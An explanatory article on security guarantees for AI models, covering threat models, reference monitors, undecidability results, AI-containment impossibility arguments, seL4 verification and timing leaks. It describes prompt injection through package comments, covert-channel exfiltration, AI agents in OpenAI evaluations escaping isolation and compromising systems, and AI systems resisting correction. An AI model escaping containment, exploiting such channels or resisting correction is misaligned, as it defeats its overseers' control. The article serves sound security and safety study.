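# Security guarantees for AI models on general-purpose computers

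## What is protected, from whom, and what counts as a guarantee

A security guarantee is a statement that a specified bad event cannot happen, or happens no more often than a stated rate, provided that certain assumptions hold. For an AI model, the bad event might be theft of the model, a leak of files it can read, or damage from commands it runs. AI models run on ordinary computers, and computability theory, which dates to the 1930s, limits what anyone can establish about programs on such machines. Researchers disagree about how much those limits constrain AI. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "guarantee" to mean that a system has passed its tests, that it fails rarely, or that someone has proved a theorem about it.

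### General-purpose computers

A general-purpose computer can run any program it is given, within the limits of its memory and time. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) described simple machines that read and write symbols on a tape, each following its own fixed table of rules. He then showed how to write any such table as a string of symbols, and designed a single machine that reads the string from its tape and produces whatever the original machine would have produced. A modern server likewise keeps its program as a file in memory, so replacing the file changes the server's task without changing its hardware.

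This flexibility also makes the machine hard to secure. One could list everything a pocket calculator does, but not everything a general-purpose computer might do, because it can run programs that nobody has written yet. Inspecting programs as they arrive has limits too. Turing proved in the same paper that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, and Rice's theorem later extended the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

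Computer security became a practical problem when organisations shared computers among people who did not trust one another. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of a panel that advised the US Air Force on machines whose users held different security clearances. The panel judged that existing equipment could serve these users if cleared staff had built the system and users could only query a database or pass messages. It saw no way to certify a machine as secure once users could write their own programs.

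Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) reported in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems, and every time had written programs that reached information they had no right to see. Saltzer and Schroeder attributed this partly to the goal of preventing all unauthorised use, which they called "a negative kind of requirement". To show that a system meets it, designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. They added that the intruder may well be a legitimate user of the machine.

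### What runs when a model is used

Consider a software company that rents a server from a cloud provider and runs a coding agent on it to fix bugs. An agent is an AI model that acts by calling tools in a loop on a user's behalf (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*). This agent may read a single code repository, the folder that holds the company's source code. It may also fetch packages, which are ready-made code published by other programmers, through one proxy, a relay that forwards requests only to an approved package source. It may not access anything else. The agent proposes its changes to a human programmer and runs code on the server to test them, so the company has given it a general-purpose computer.

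Each action the agent takes involves several layers. At the top are the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. For the largest models, this file takes up terabytes. In this example, it is on the rented server too. Serving software loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, splits the incoming text into tokens (words or parts of words), and generates a reply one token at a time. Another program, the agent framework, reads the reply and carries out any request in it to open a file or run a command. The framework then adds the result to the text for the next round.

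The framework in turn depends on the operating system, whose core, the kernel, grants access to files and network connections. The kernel usually grants this access inside a sandbox, which limits the files, tools and networks a program can reach. All of this software runs on the cloud provider's processors, memory and network cards.

A model's weights only turn numbers into other numbers. Apart from physical side effects such as timing, the model affects the world only when lower-level software acts on its output. A defender can add a check at each point where the output passes to that software.

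### Four threat models

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. The rented server faces at least four.

Someone may want to steal a model's weights to avoid the cost of training it and to use it without restrictions or monitoring. The research organisation RAND (2024) gave the reported training cost of GPT-4, then among the strongest models, as $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND listed 38 routes to the weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and graded attackers into five classes by their resources. The experts it interviewed generally agreed that an organisation's own staff are also a significant source of risk.

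An attacker with no access to the server can still manipulate the agent through what it reads, a technique called prompt injection. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker supplies instructions through one of the agent's own input channels, from indirect injection, in which the agent retrieves a web page, document, file or tool response that contains the instructions. For the coding agent, an attacker could put the instructions in a comment inside a package. The attack works because a language model receives its user's instructions and all other text as a single stream of tokens, with no reliable marking of which is which. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) centres its analysis on this weakness.

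A model may also act outside its task without an attacker, through error or because training rewarded the wrong thing. This can be hard to recognise from the action alone. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that the same action may be legitimate or a violation, depending on whose instruction led to it and which objective it serves. The framework therefore checks separately whether an agent is pursuing an authorised objective and whether its commands come from an authenticated source.

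In the summer of 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI concluded that alignment (making a model behave as intended) had failed as much as security had. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accordingly treats alignment, monitoring and security as separate safeguards, and describes security measures as limiting what AI systems can access or affect.

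The last potential attacker is the operator who owns the hardware. The cloud provider's staff can, in principle, replace the operating system, copy the disks or attach equipment to the memory. Much of computer security excludes this attacker by assumption. Anderson's design, for instance, relies on adequate physical security and properly working hardware.

Protection against one of these attackers does not protect against the others. Even if the company encrypts the stored weights, restricts its staff accounts and stops every thief, a poisoned comment in a package still reaches the model, because reading packages is part of the agent's job. A filter that removed every poisoned comment would not stop a model that left its task unprompted. A perfect sandbox would contain the agent, but the cloud provider controls the layer beneath the sandbox and can read the repository from there. A processor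 that hides its memory from the provider does not prevent the agent from misbehaving. RAND notes that even within theft alone, strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others.

Someone who plants text in a package can act only through the model, so a guarantee that holds whatever the model outputs covers both planted text and a model that misbehaves by itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this approach by treating the model as untrusted and trying to block prohibited actions regardless of their cause. The model then also counts as a possible attacker of the checking machinery, which has to withstand any request the model sends it.

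### Bad event, assumptions and strength

A usable guarantee specifies a bad event, a set of assumptions, and a strength. The bad event must be definite enough for an observer to tell whether it occurred, such as "the server opens a connection to any address but the proxy's" rather than "the agent misbehaves". The assumptions are the conditions that must be true for the guarantee to hold, such as the kernel having no exploitable bugs. The strength is the range of situations that the guarantee covers.

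Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, rank strength on three levels. Writing S for the set of adversarial scenarios about which a guarantee makes a claim, they order the levels like this:

S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal)

An empirical guarantee covers only the inputs that someone has tried. If a team of hired attackers spends a month on the coding agent and gets nothing out, the company knows only that those attempts failed. According to Anderson, after an unsuccessful break-in exercise, one can say only that the security of the system is unknown.

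A distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, such as the bug reports that the company receives in a normal year. Tests on a random sample can support it. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 independent tasks would all pass with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 3,000 passes without a failure justify the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000. The claim no longer applies if the distribution changes, and an attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and one who learns from each failure will probably do better. Moon and Varshney argue that training a model to behave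 well can provide a distributional guarantee at best.

A universal guarantee covers every case of a defined kind. In Moon and Varshney's version, no action the model can request leads to a forbidden effect, and they prove this for a small agent framework.

The ranking is useful, but it measures coverage and leaves out how likely the assumptions are to be true. Moon and Varshney's theorem covers every action that passes through the checked interface, and it assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. They say that the theorem does not cover kernel bugs or chip faults. A universal guarantee whose assumptions are false may protect less than an unproven sandbox that has survived years of attack. No proof can ensure that the written policy forbids what its writers wanted to forbid.

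### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

A guarantee's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not it deserves to be. If the guarantee is that the coding agent connects only to the proxy, the trusted computing base includes the chips, the kernel, the sandbox, the proxy and the list of approved addresses, but not the packages or the model.

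If a company relies on having trained its model never to send data elsewhere, the model's weights become part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues object that a trained-in rule holds only with a probability that depends on the inputs and the context, and that nobody can verify a language model as one would verify a small piece of ordinary code. They compare relying on such a rule to building memory protection on a hardware lock that works most of the time.

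The usual alternative is a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempted action against a policy before letting it through. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how an existing system could meet none of these requirements. The hardware of the Honeywell 635 computer acted as a kind of monitor by confining each user's program to its own region of memory. But the operating system, GCOS III, mostly ran with that confinement suspended, even while doing work on a user's behalf, so the hardware did not check every access. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have made the monitor too large to analyse completely, because the operating system and its supporting software came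 to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. The system was not tamperproof either, since several teams of testers had already broken in.

For the coding agent, the monitor could be the sandbox, which controls file access, together with the proxy, which controls network requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a monitor to be spread over several points, provided that together they intercept every security-relevant action before it happens and the agent cannot bypass them.

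### Sound, complete and decidable

A monitor's check is sound if it never passes an unsafe case, and complete if it never rejects a safe one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, but achieving both is hard. For example, a proxy that blocks all traffic is sound, and one that forwards all traffic is complete.

A question is decidable if a single procedure answers it correctly in every case and always finishes. "Is this address on the approved list?" is decidable, and a few lines of code can check it soundly and completely. "Will this script ever contact an address that is not on the list?" is undecidable for scripts in general, with no limit on memory or time. Turing proved that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print a given symbol, and the same argument applies to sending a message. Any check that always returns a verdict will therefore either refuse some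 harmless scripts or pass some harmful ones.

Security engineers generally either refuse some harmless scripts or avoid having to predict what a script will do. The proxy can let the script run and allow or block each connection as the script attempts it, which replaces one undecidable question with a series of easy ones. This works only for bad events that are visible at a checkpoint that examines one action at a time.

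### Three guarantees for the coding agent

The company might want all of the following for its server.

| Guarantee | Bad event | Main assumptions | Strength sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The agent reads a file outside the repository and its fetched packages, or connects to anything but the proxy | Every access passes through the monitor; kernel, sandbox and proxy work correctly | Universal, over all actions the agent can attempt |
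| Conduct | The agent proposes a change that plants a security hole | Future tasks resemble the sampled ones; reviewers recognise a planted hole | Distributional, for example at most 1 task in 1,000 |
| Secrecy from the owner | The cloud provider reads the repository or the weights | The processor really does keep its memory secret, and its maker's keys are safe | Universal, over any software the provider runs |

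A reference monitor is well suited to enforcing the boundary guarantee, which resembles the policy that Moon and Varshney verified. Under that policy, an agent may read only inside one folder, call only listed tools and take only a limited number of steps. The boundary guarantee restricts where the agent may connect but not what its permitted requests carry, so the agent could pass information out through its choice and timing of package requests. This is a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody built it to. The guarantee also doesn't protect against an administrator who copies the weights straight from the disk.

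Harmful conduct is hard to detect because no single action reveals it. The agent is allowed to propose code changes, and harmful changes pass through the same interface as good ones. They differ in what the code does when it runs, which is a semantic property, but the monitor records only that the agent has submitted some text. The company can review a sample of the changes and estimate how often they are harmful. Whether it can do better depends on how much it is willing to restrict the code the agent may write.

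The trusted computing base for the boundary guarantee includes the kernel and the sandbox. But when the goal is secrecy from the computer's owner, the attacker may control both, so the company has to rely on the chip.

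## The view that no complete guarantee is possible

The company would like a tool that correctly determines whether each code change its agent proposes is safe to run. Some researchers hold that no such tool can exist for programs in general, and that the same obstacle rules out a complete guarantee for any sufficiently capable AI system. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) draws on several fields to argue that nobody can fully control advanced AI. The mathematical part of the case starts from a theorem about whether programs ever stop.

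### The halting theorem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program's text and any input, and correctly reports in finite time whether the program halts on that input.

Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* why two obvious methods for telling whether a program will ever stop fail. A tester could run the program and wait, but one who gives up after a million steps will misjudge a program that stops after 1,000,001. The tester could instead watch for the machine to return exactly to an earlier state, which would prove that it is in an endless loop. But some programs run forever without repeating a state, because they keep filling more memory.

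The proof rules out every other method too. It works because one program can read another's text as data, as Turing's universal machine does.

1. Suppose that a program H solves the halting problem. Given any program P and any input, H always finishes and always answers correctly.
2. Write a new program D that takes the text of a program P. D uses H to find out whether P halts when P's input is its own text. If H answers yes, D loops forever. If H answers no, D stops.
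3. Run D on its own text. If H answers that D halts, D loops forever, so H is wrong. If H answers that D does not halt, D stops, so H is wrong again.
4. H was supposed to be right every time, so H cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs and all inputs. Every candidate for H gives a wrong answer, or no answer, on at least one program. Many individual programs are still easy to judge. For example, a program that never jumps back to an earlier instruction always halts.

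### Rice's theorem

A procedure that could answer most security questions could also be used to solve the halting problem, which no procedure can solve, so it cannot exist. This is true even though whether a program halts is seldom a security question.

Take the property "this program never sends data outside", and suppose that a checker C decides it correctly for every program. Given any program P and input x, one can write a new program Q that does the following:

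1. Q runs P on x, but diverts anything P tries to send into scratch space on the same machine.
2. If P finishes, Q sends one byte to an outside address.

Q sends data outside exactly when P halts on x, so C's answer about Q would also determine whether P halts. C would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nobody has to run Q, since C only reads its text. Without the diversion in step 1, P might send data and then run forever, so Q would send data even though P never halts. Evans handles the same difficulty in a proof about viruses by giving P a temporary copy of the file system.

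H. G. Rice published the general result in 1953. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. The theorem strictly concerns the function a program computes, so it applies to the example only if sent data counts as part of the program's output.

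The general proof has the same structure. Consider a silent program, which runs forever and outputs nothing, and choose a program B so that exactly one of the two has the property. Let Q run P on x silently and then behave like B. Q computes the same function as B if P halts on x, and the same function as the silent program if it doesn't. Anyone who could tell whether Q has the property could therefore tell whether P halts on x. In the example, the silent program never sends data, and B sends one byte.

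The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. A simple search can establish whether a script contains a certain address, but a script that doesn't contain it might still assemble it from pieces while running.

### Leaking rights and detecting viruses

Computer security has its own versions of these results. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) modeled only a system's permissions, using an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (such as a running process) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects can change the table only through a fixed set of commands. A command may check that certain rights are present, then add or remove rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. Commands contain no loops or branches, because Harrison and colleagues wanted to keep general-purpose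 computation out of the model.

A right leaks when a command adds it to a table cell that did not contain it. Some leaks are intentional, as when an owner shares a file, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before asking whether the others can leak a right. Similarly, if the coding agent on the rented server could start helper agents and pass permissions to them, the company would want to know whether any series of handovers could let a helper bypass the proxy.

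Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer the question for every protection system and every starting table. Their proof builds a Turing machine out of permissions. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the subject that represents the next square. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is reading that square, the machine's state. Each command carries out one kind of move, and creating a subject lengthens the tape. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no procedure can determine for every machine whether that will happen.

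Harrison and colleagues also showed that it is impossible to write a separate algorithm for every system. They encoded a universal machine in a single system with a fixed set of commands, and no procedure gives the right answer for every starting table of that system.

Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that a detector could always tell from a program's text whether it was a virus. Cohen then described a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector clears it. If the detector reports a virus, the program infects nothing and so is not a virus. If the detector clears the program, it spreads and so is a virus. Every detector therefore misjudges at least one program, though different detectors may fail on different programs.

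Cohen also argued that watching what programs do does not help in general, because viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Only certain inputs trigger this behaviour, so a detector would have to judge those inputs by their text, which leads back to the original problem. Cohen concluded in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

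### From viruses to superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. They had circulated a version of it since 2016. It runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and otherwise lets it act.
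2. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that decides whether running R on D would harm humans.
3. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. Write a program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then does something that harms humans. T cannot affect the outside world by itself, so HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T halts.
4. Applied to HaltHarm, the procedure Harm would solve the halting problem. So Harm cannot exist.
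5. Assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal machine, that D can include any input to such a machine, and that at least one operation available to R harms humans. Then no procedure can decide whether R will cause harm, and containment is incomputable.

The first four steps concern arbitrary programs, and the fifth extends the result to a superintelligence. Depending on the state of the world, the machine may be given any program to simulate, so the fifth step treats one machine in every possible state of the world as equivalent to every program on every input. Harrison and colleagues took a similar approach when they fixed one system and varied its starting table.

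The definition of containment in step 1 requires a strategy that allows everything harmless, so a box that let nothing out would not qualify. Alfonseca and colleagues regard complete isolation as an extreme option that would sacrifice the machine's potential benefits.

They also reject restricting the machine to programs that people can verify. In their view, formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think it would need all of these to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They add that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide in general whether a machine is superintelligent, so people might not recognise one when it arrived.

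Alfonseca and colleagues suggest how hard the problem would be in practice by comparing it with finding "busy beavers", the machines of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. Some procedure can identify them correctly for any one size, but the procedures must become more complex without limit as the machines grow. They think it reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligence would be harder still. The comparison is plausible, but they do not prove it.

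Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems about as intelligent as humans across many fields. Alfonseca told Yuan (2021) that people would not be able to fully control AGI either, because such systems would be equivalent to people, and nobody can control a person in all circumstances. Alfonseca also acknowledged that the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise" if nobody ever builds AGI. CSER, a research centre on existential risk, objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety.

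### Using an AI as the checker

Perhaps a very capable AI could check programs and decline to answer when it was unsure. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved a limit on such systems, using these definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
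- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In the simplest version of the proof, a system A always finishes and judges whether programs halt. A program G calls A to judge whether G itself halts. If A outputs that G halts, G loops forever. If A outputs anything else, G halts immediately.

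An accurate A cannot answer that G halts, because G would then loop and the answer would be false. So A gives some other answer, and G halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that G halts. A can never give that answer, so people who trust A can solve a problem that A cannot. The theorem needs the assumption of trust because the proof depends on A being accurate.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether a program ever enters a state designated as harmful. For the coding agent, this would mean that an accurate and trusted AI reviewer must withhold approval from some program that its users can prove harmless. The reviewer would be sound but incomplete, and the theorem does not imply that it would ever approve a harmful program.

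Loosening the requirements does not remove the limit. One version of the theorem lets the system answer with probabilities that are within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system that always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet the system always declines to judge it. In another version, for any time limit T, a short proof shows that a certain program does not halt within T steps, but an accurate system needs almost T steps to reach that answer. Developers could train a new system to handle G, but the same construction would yield another program that the new system could not handle.

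Panigrahy and Sharan describe these as worst-case results and say that a system subject to them could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The difficult programs all refer to the system judging them. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that such self-reference may not be implausible once systems have general-purpose capabilities.

### Self-modification and towers of supervisors

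The arguments so far concern programs that don't change. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) also considers systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can check a fixed, finite system, but argues that the search may be impossibly slow and that no procedure can certify safety across all finite configurations.

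For systems that change, let Φ(x) be the next version of program x, and let P be the set of acceptable behaviours. One step of self-modification preserves the system's status if both versions are acceptable or neither is:

x behaves acceptably ⟺ Φ(x) behaves acceptably

Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure can decide, for every program x, whether x keeps its status as acceptable or unacceptable after modification. The proof assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, that a program that never outputs anything is unacceptable and remains so after modification, and that at least one acceptable program becomes unacceptable. Keeping the same status is then a semantic property that the silent program has and the program that becomes unacceptable lacks, so Rice's theorem applies.

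The theorem is too weak to support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that nobody can carry a safety certificate forward through self-modification unless the system's behaviour has stopped changing. In Gumbau Mezquita's example showing that the assumptions can hold, a program is acceptable if it answers every input, and the modification leaves it able to answer only the input 0. Every acceptable program becomes unacceptable, so anyone with a certificate for the current version knows that the next version will be unacceptable. The undecidable question is whether the current version is acceptable.

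A simpler example does support the conclusion for some kinds of self-modification. Suppose that an agent stores a script without running it, and that its next version runs the script. The current version is harmless, but certifying it does not show whether the next version is. That depends entirely on the script, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can correctly decide, for every script, whether it is harmless.

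The system could stop after each change and wait for a new check. Gumbau Mezquita notes that if it keeps running instead, it acts without a certificate for a period.

Several proposals for overseeing advanced systems have one AI supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita sees a dilemma in this approach. A supervisor that examines only a limited set of behaviours will miss some violations, because for any finite set of inputs, it is possible to write a program that behaves well on all of them and badly on every other input. A supervisor able to judge everything a general AI might do would have to be a general AI itself, and if it also modifies itself, nobody can certify in advance that it will keep supervising correctly. Adding a supervisor for the supervisor creates the same problem, so the top supervisor in any finite chain remains uncertified.

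This argument assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself, so the theorem about towers does not cover a supervisor whose code never changes. Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a supervisor can inspect only part of the system's behaviour. That objection applies to a supervisor that tests samples of behaviour, but a mathematical proof about a program's text can cover all inputs at once.

### Haider's philosophical version

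The proofs about harm assume a precise definition of harm. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider also asks whether anyone could write one and whether an AI would comply with it. Haider defines complete control as being able to predict an AI's actions fully and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. The paper gives five reasons why nobody could have such control over AGI or superintelligence.

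Haider calls the first reason incompleteness, after Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently powerful formal system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. By analogy, some orders defeat themselves, such as "Disobey this order". The second reason, indeterminacy, is that facts alone do not settle what an AI ought to do, and that perhaps no set of rules fully captures morality. For example, a self-driving car that must endanger either pedestrians or its passengers should act differently under different moral theories.

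Incorrigibility means that an AI may resist correction even if its designers have settled on the right values. Haider cites work by Soares and colleagues on AI systems designed to be indifferent to being switched off. Such a system would not resist shutdown, but it would also have no reason to keep its off switch working, and might build successors without one.

Haider's argument from unverifiability uses Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. An AI that acts only when it can prove that the results will be good would face this problem if it wanted to build a more powerful successor. It could not predict everything the successor would do, so it would have to prove that the successor's reasoning is reliable, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues argue for the last reason, incomputability.

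These reasons differ in strength. A self-defeating order has no correct response, but this does not affect ordinary orders such as "connect only to the proxy". The claim that rules cannot capture morality is philosophically contested, and it matters more for judging an agent's conduct than for enforcing a list of approved addresses. The last two arguments rest on theorems, so their strength depends on whether real systems satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

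### What the holders recommend

Most of these researchers do not conclude that security work is futile. Cohen proposed accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others, and thought users should run a variety of defences. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. They point out that people use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

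Haider recommends giving up on absolute control and managing risk instead. Developers would devote their computing power, time and money to detecting and limiting departures from expected behaviour. They would monitor the system while it runs and have humans oversee its decisions. They would still use formal verification as an imperfect aid.

In Gumbau Mezquita's account, each practical option gives something up. Confining an agent with a simple, decidable monitor removes some of its abilities. Requiring a proof before every action blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long. Certifying a system to 99.9% confidence after each change gives up certainty, and the system may still fail on inputs just outside the tests.

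In a 2012 paper that Alfonseca and colleagues quote, Yampolskiy took the stricter view that people should never let an AI out of its confinement, whatever the circumstances.

People who hold this view also disagree about whether restricting a system can help. Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricted programs useless for containing a superintelligence, because the restrictions would remove the abilities that make it worth building. Harrison and colleagues thought their theorem should not discourage people trying to verify operating systems, who would only have to work on restricted classes of systems or on one system at a time.

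## The view that restricted systems can be proved secure

Harrison and colleagues left open the possibility of proving restricted systems secure, and people who work on formal verification pursue it. They write a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise written specification, and a computer checks the proof. They accept that no procedure can decide for every program whether it is secure. But an engineer who needs one secure system can design it so that a proof is possible, and a company can refuse to run any program without a proof.

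Refusing to run programs without valid proofs is practical because checking a proof is decidable. A formal proof is a finite list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. A checker can therefore go through the list and accept or reject the proof, regardless of who wrote it or how. This makes the policy sound, but by Rice's theorem it cannot also be complete for a property such as "never contacts an unlisted address", so it will reject some safe programs.

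A proof can also cover behaviour that goes on forever, which no test could observe in full. Suppose the coding agent's proxy is a short program that loops forever. On each pass it reads a request, looks up the address, and opens a connection only if the address is on the approved list. Consider the statement "every connection so far went to an approved address". It is true before the first pass, because there have been no connections. If it is true before a given pass, it is still true afterwards, because the pass either opens a connection to an approved address or opens none. By induction, it is always true. Such a statement is called an invariant, and much of the work of verification is finding the right invariants.

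### The seL4 kernel

Most of the evidence that this can work for real software comes from seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system kernel cut down to a minimum. It controls memory, running programs and the messages between them, and leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. Klein (2009) reported the first known proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. Functional correctness means that the C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation. The seL4 project points out that the proof also rules out classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, without anyone having to search for them.

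A kernel could still follow its specification perfectly and be insecure, if the specification let programs read each other's memory. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe further proofs that link the specification to security properties:

- Integrity means that a program can change data only if it holds a right to change it.
- Confidentiality means that a program can learn nothing about data it has no right to read. If two runs differ only in such data, the program observes the same thing in both.

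The seL4 project now also lists availability, which means that one program cannot deny another the resources it is entitled to.

Rights in seL4 are capabilities, unforgeable tokens that name an object and what the holder may do with it. The rules for passing them on derive from a restricted model of permissions called take-grant. Lipton and Snyder (1977) showed in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* that the model's limited commands allow a fast procedure to always determine whether a right can leak, a question that Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable in general. In take-grant, a program can gain a right only through a chain of existing links to a holder, so two groups of programs with no link between them stay separate.

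A faulty compiler could still turn correct C code into an incorrect program. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems (the research group behind the kernel), lists proofs that the executable code matches the C code on two types of processor, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, so users of those processors don't have to trust the compiler.

This took a great deal of work for a small program. By Trustworthy Systems' count, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C with 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Design, documentation, implementation and verification took about 25 person-years, including the development of new tools. Linux, which most servers run, has tens of millions of lines of code.

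The seL4 project names five things that the proofs take for granted:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | The hand-written machine instructions in the kernel do what the specification expects of them |
| Boot code | The kernel starts up with memory and rights set correctly |
| Machine interface | The kernel's low-level operations on the processor, such as managing its caches, have the expected effects |
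| Hardware | The processor and memory behave as documented and do not fail |
| Direct memory access (DMA) | Devices that write to memory without going through the processor are switched off, trusted or confined |

The last row matters a good deal for the rented server, because a network card that could write anywhere in memory could overwrite the kernel, and no proof about the kernel's code would prevent it. Whoever configures the system also chooses the access rights, and the proofs don't show that those choices are safe. If the company mistakenly gave its agent's tools a capability for the network card, seL4 would let them use it.

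### Leaks through timing

In January 2018, Kocher and colleagues published *Spectre Attacks*, which gave reason to doubt the assumption about hardware. Modern processors save time by starting early on the instructions that will probably come next, and they discard the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work still changes which data is in the cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. Another program may detect the change by timing its own memory accesses, and so learn data it is not permitted to read. The processors were working as documented, because their manuals specify what each instruction computes but not how long it takes.

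Trustworthy Systems had openly excluded this problem from its confidentiality proof. The proof assumes that its hardware model captures every relevant information channel, and Trustworthy Systems adds, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel, which are places such as memory where one program could leave data for another, but it does not cover timing channels. So Spectre did not contradict any theorem about seL4, and the proofs of correctness and integrity do not use the false assumption. But a company that wanted to hide model weights from other programs on the same processor could not rely on the confidentiality theorem alone.

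The seL4 researchers responded by extending the kernel's control to timing as well as memory. In *Time Protection* (2019), Ge, Yarom and colleagues modified seL4 to give each group of programs its own share of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel. When the processor switches between groups, the kernel clears the smaller caches and the processor's prediction records. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, so that programs can't learn anything from how long the clearing took.

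This defence depends on the processor, because a kernel can clear a record only if the processor provides a way to do so. In *No Security Without Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Yarom and Heiser found channels on Intel and Arm processors that no available instruction closed, and called for a new contract between hardware and software. Wistoff and colleagues (2021) showed that such a contract is feasible. They added an instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor to clear the remaining records, and the channels they had measured disappeared. This protects only programs that take turns on one core. Programs that run simultaneously on different cores still compete for memory bandwidth, which mainstream processors cannot strictly divide between them.

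It therefore looks possible to prove confidentiality, including against leaks through timing, on hardware designed for that purpose. But a company that rents an ordinary server has to use whatever processor the server has.

### Proof as a plan for advanced AI

Some AI researchers want to apply the same method to systems far more capable than a kernel. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AGI. An AI cannot make a false theorem true, however intelligent it is, and a proof checker can be a very small program. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and the proof that it is safe, and trust only the checker and the specification. They also proposed hardware that runs only code with a proof of compliance. They hoped that AI could extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite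 it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify than the network.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

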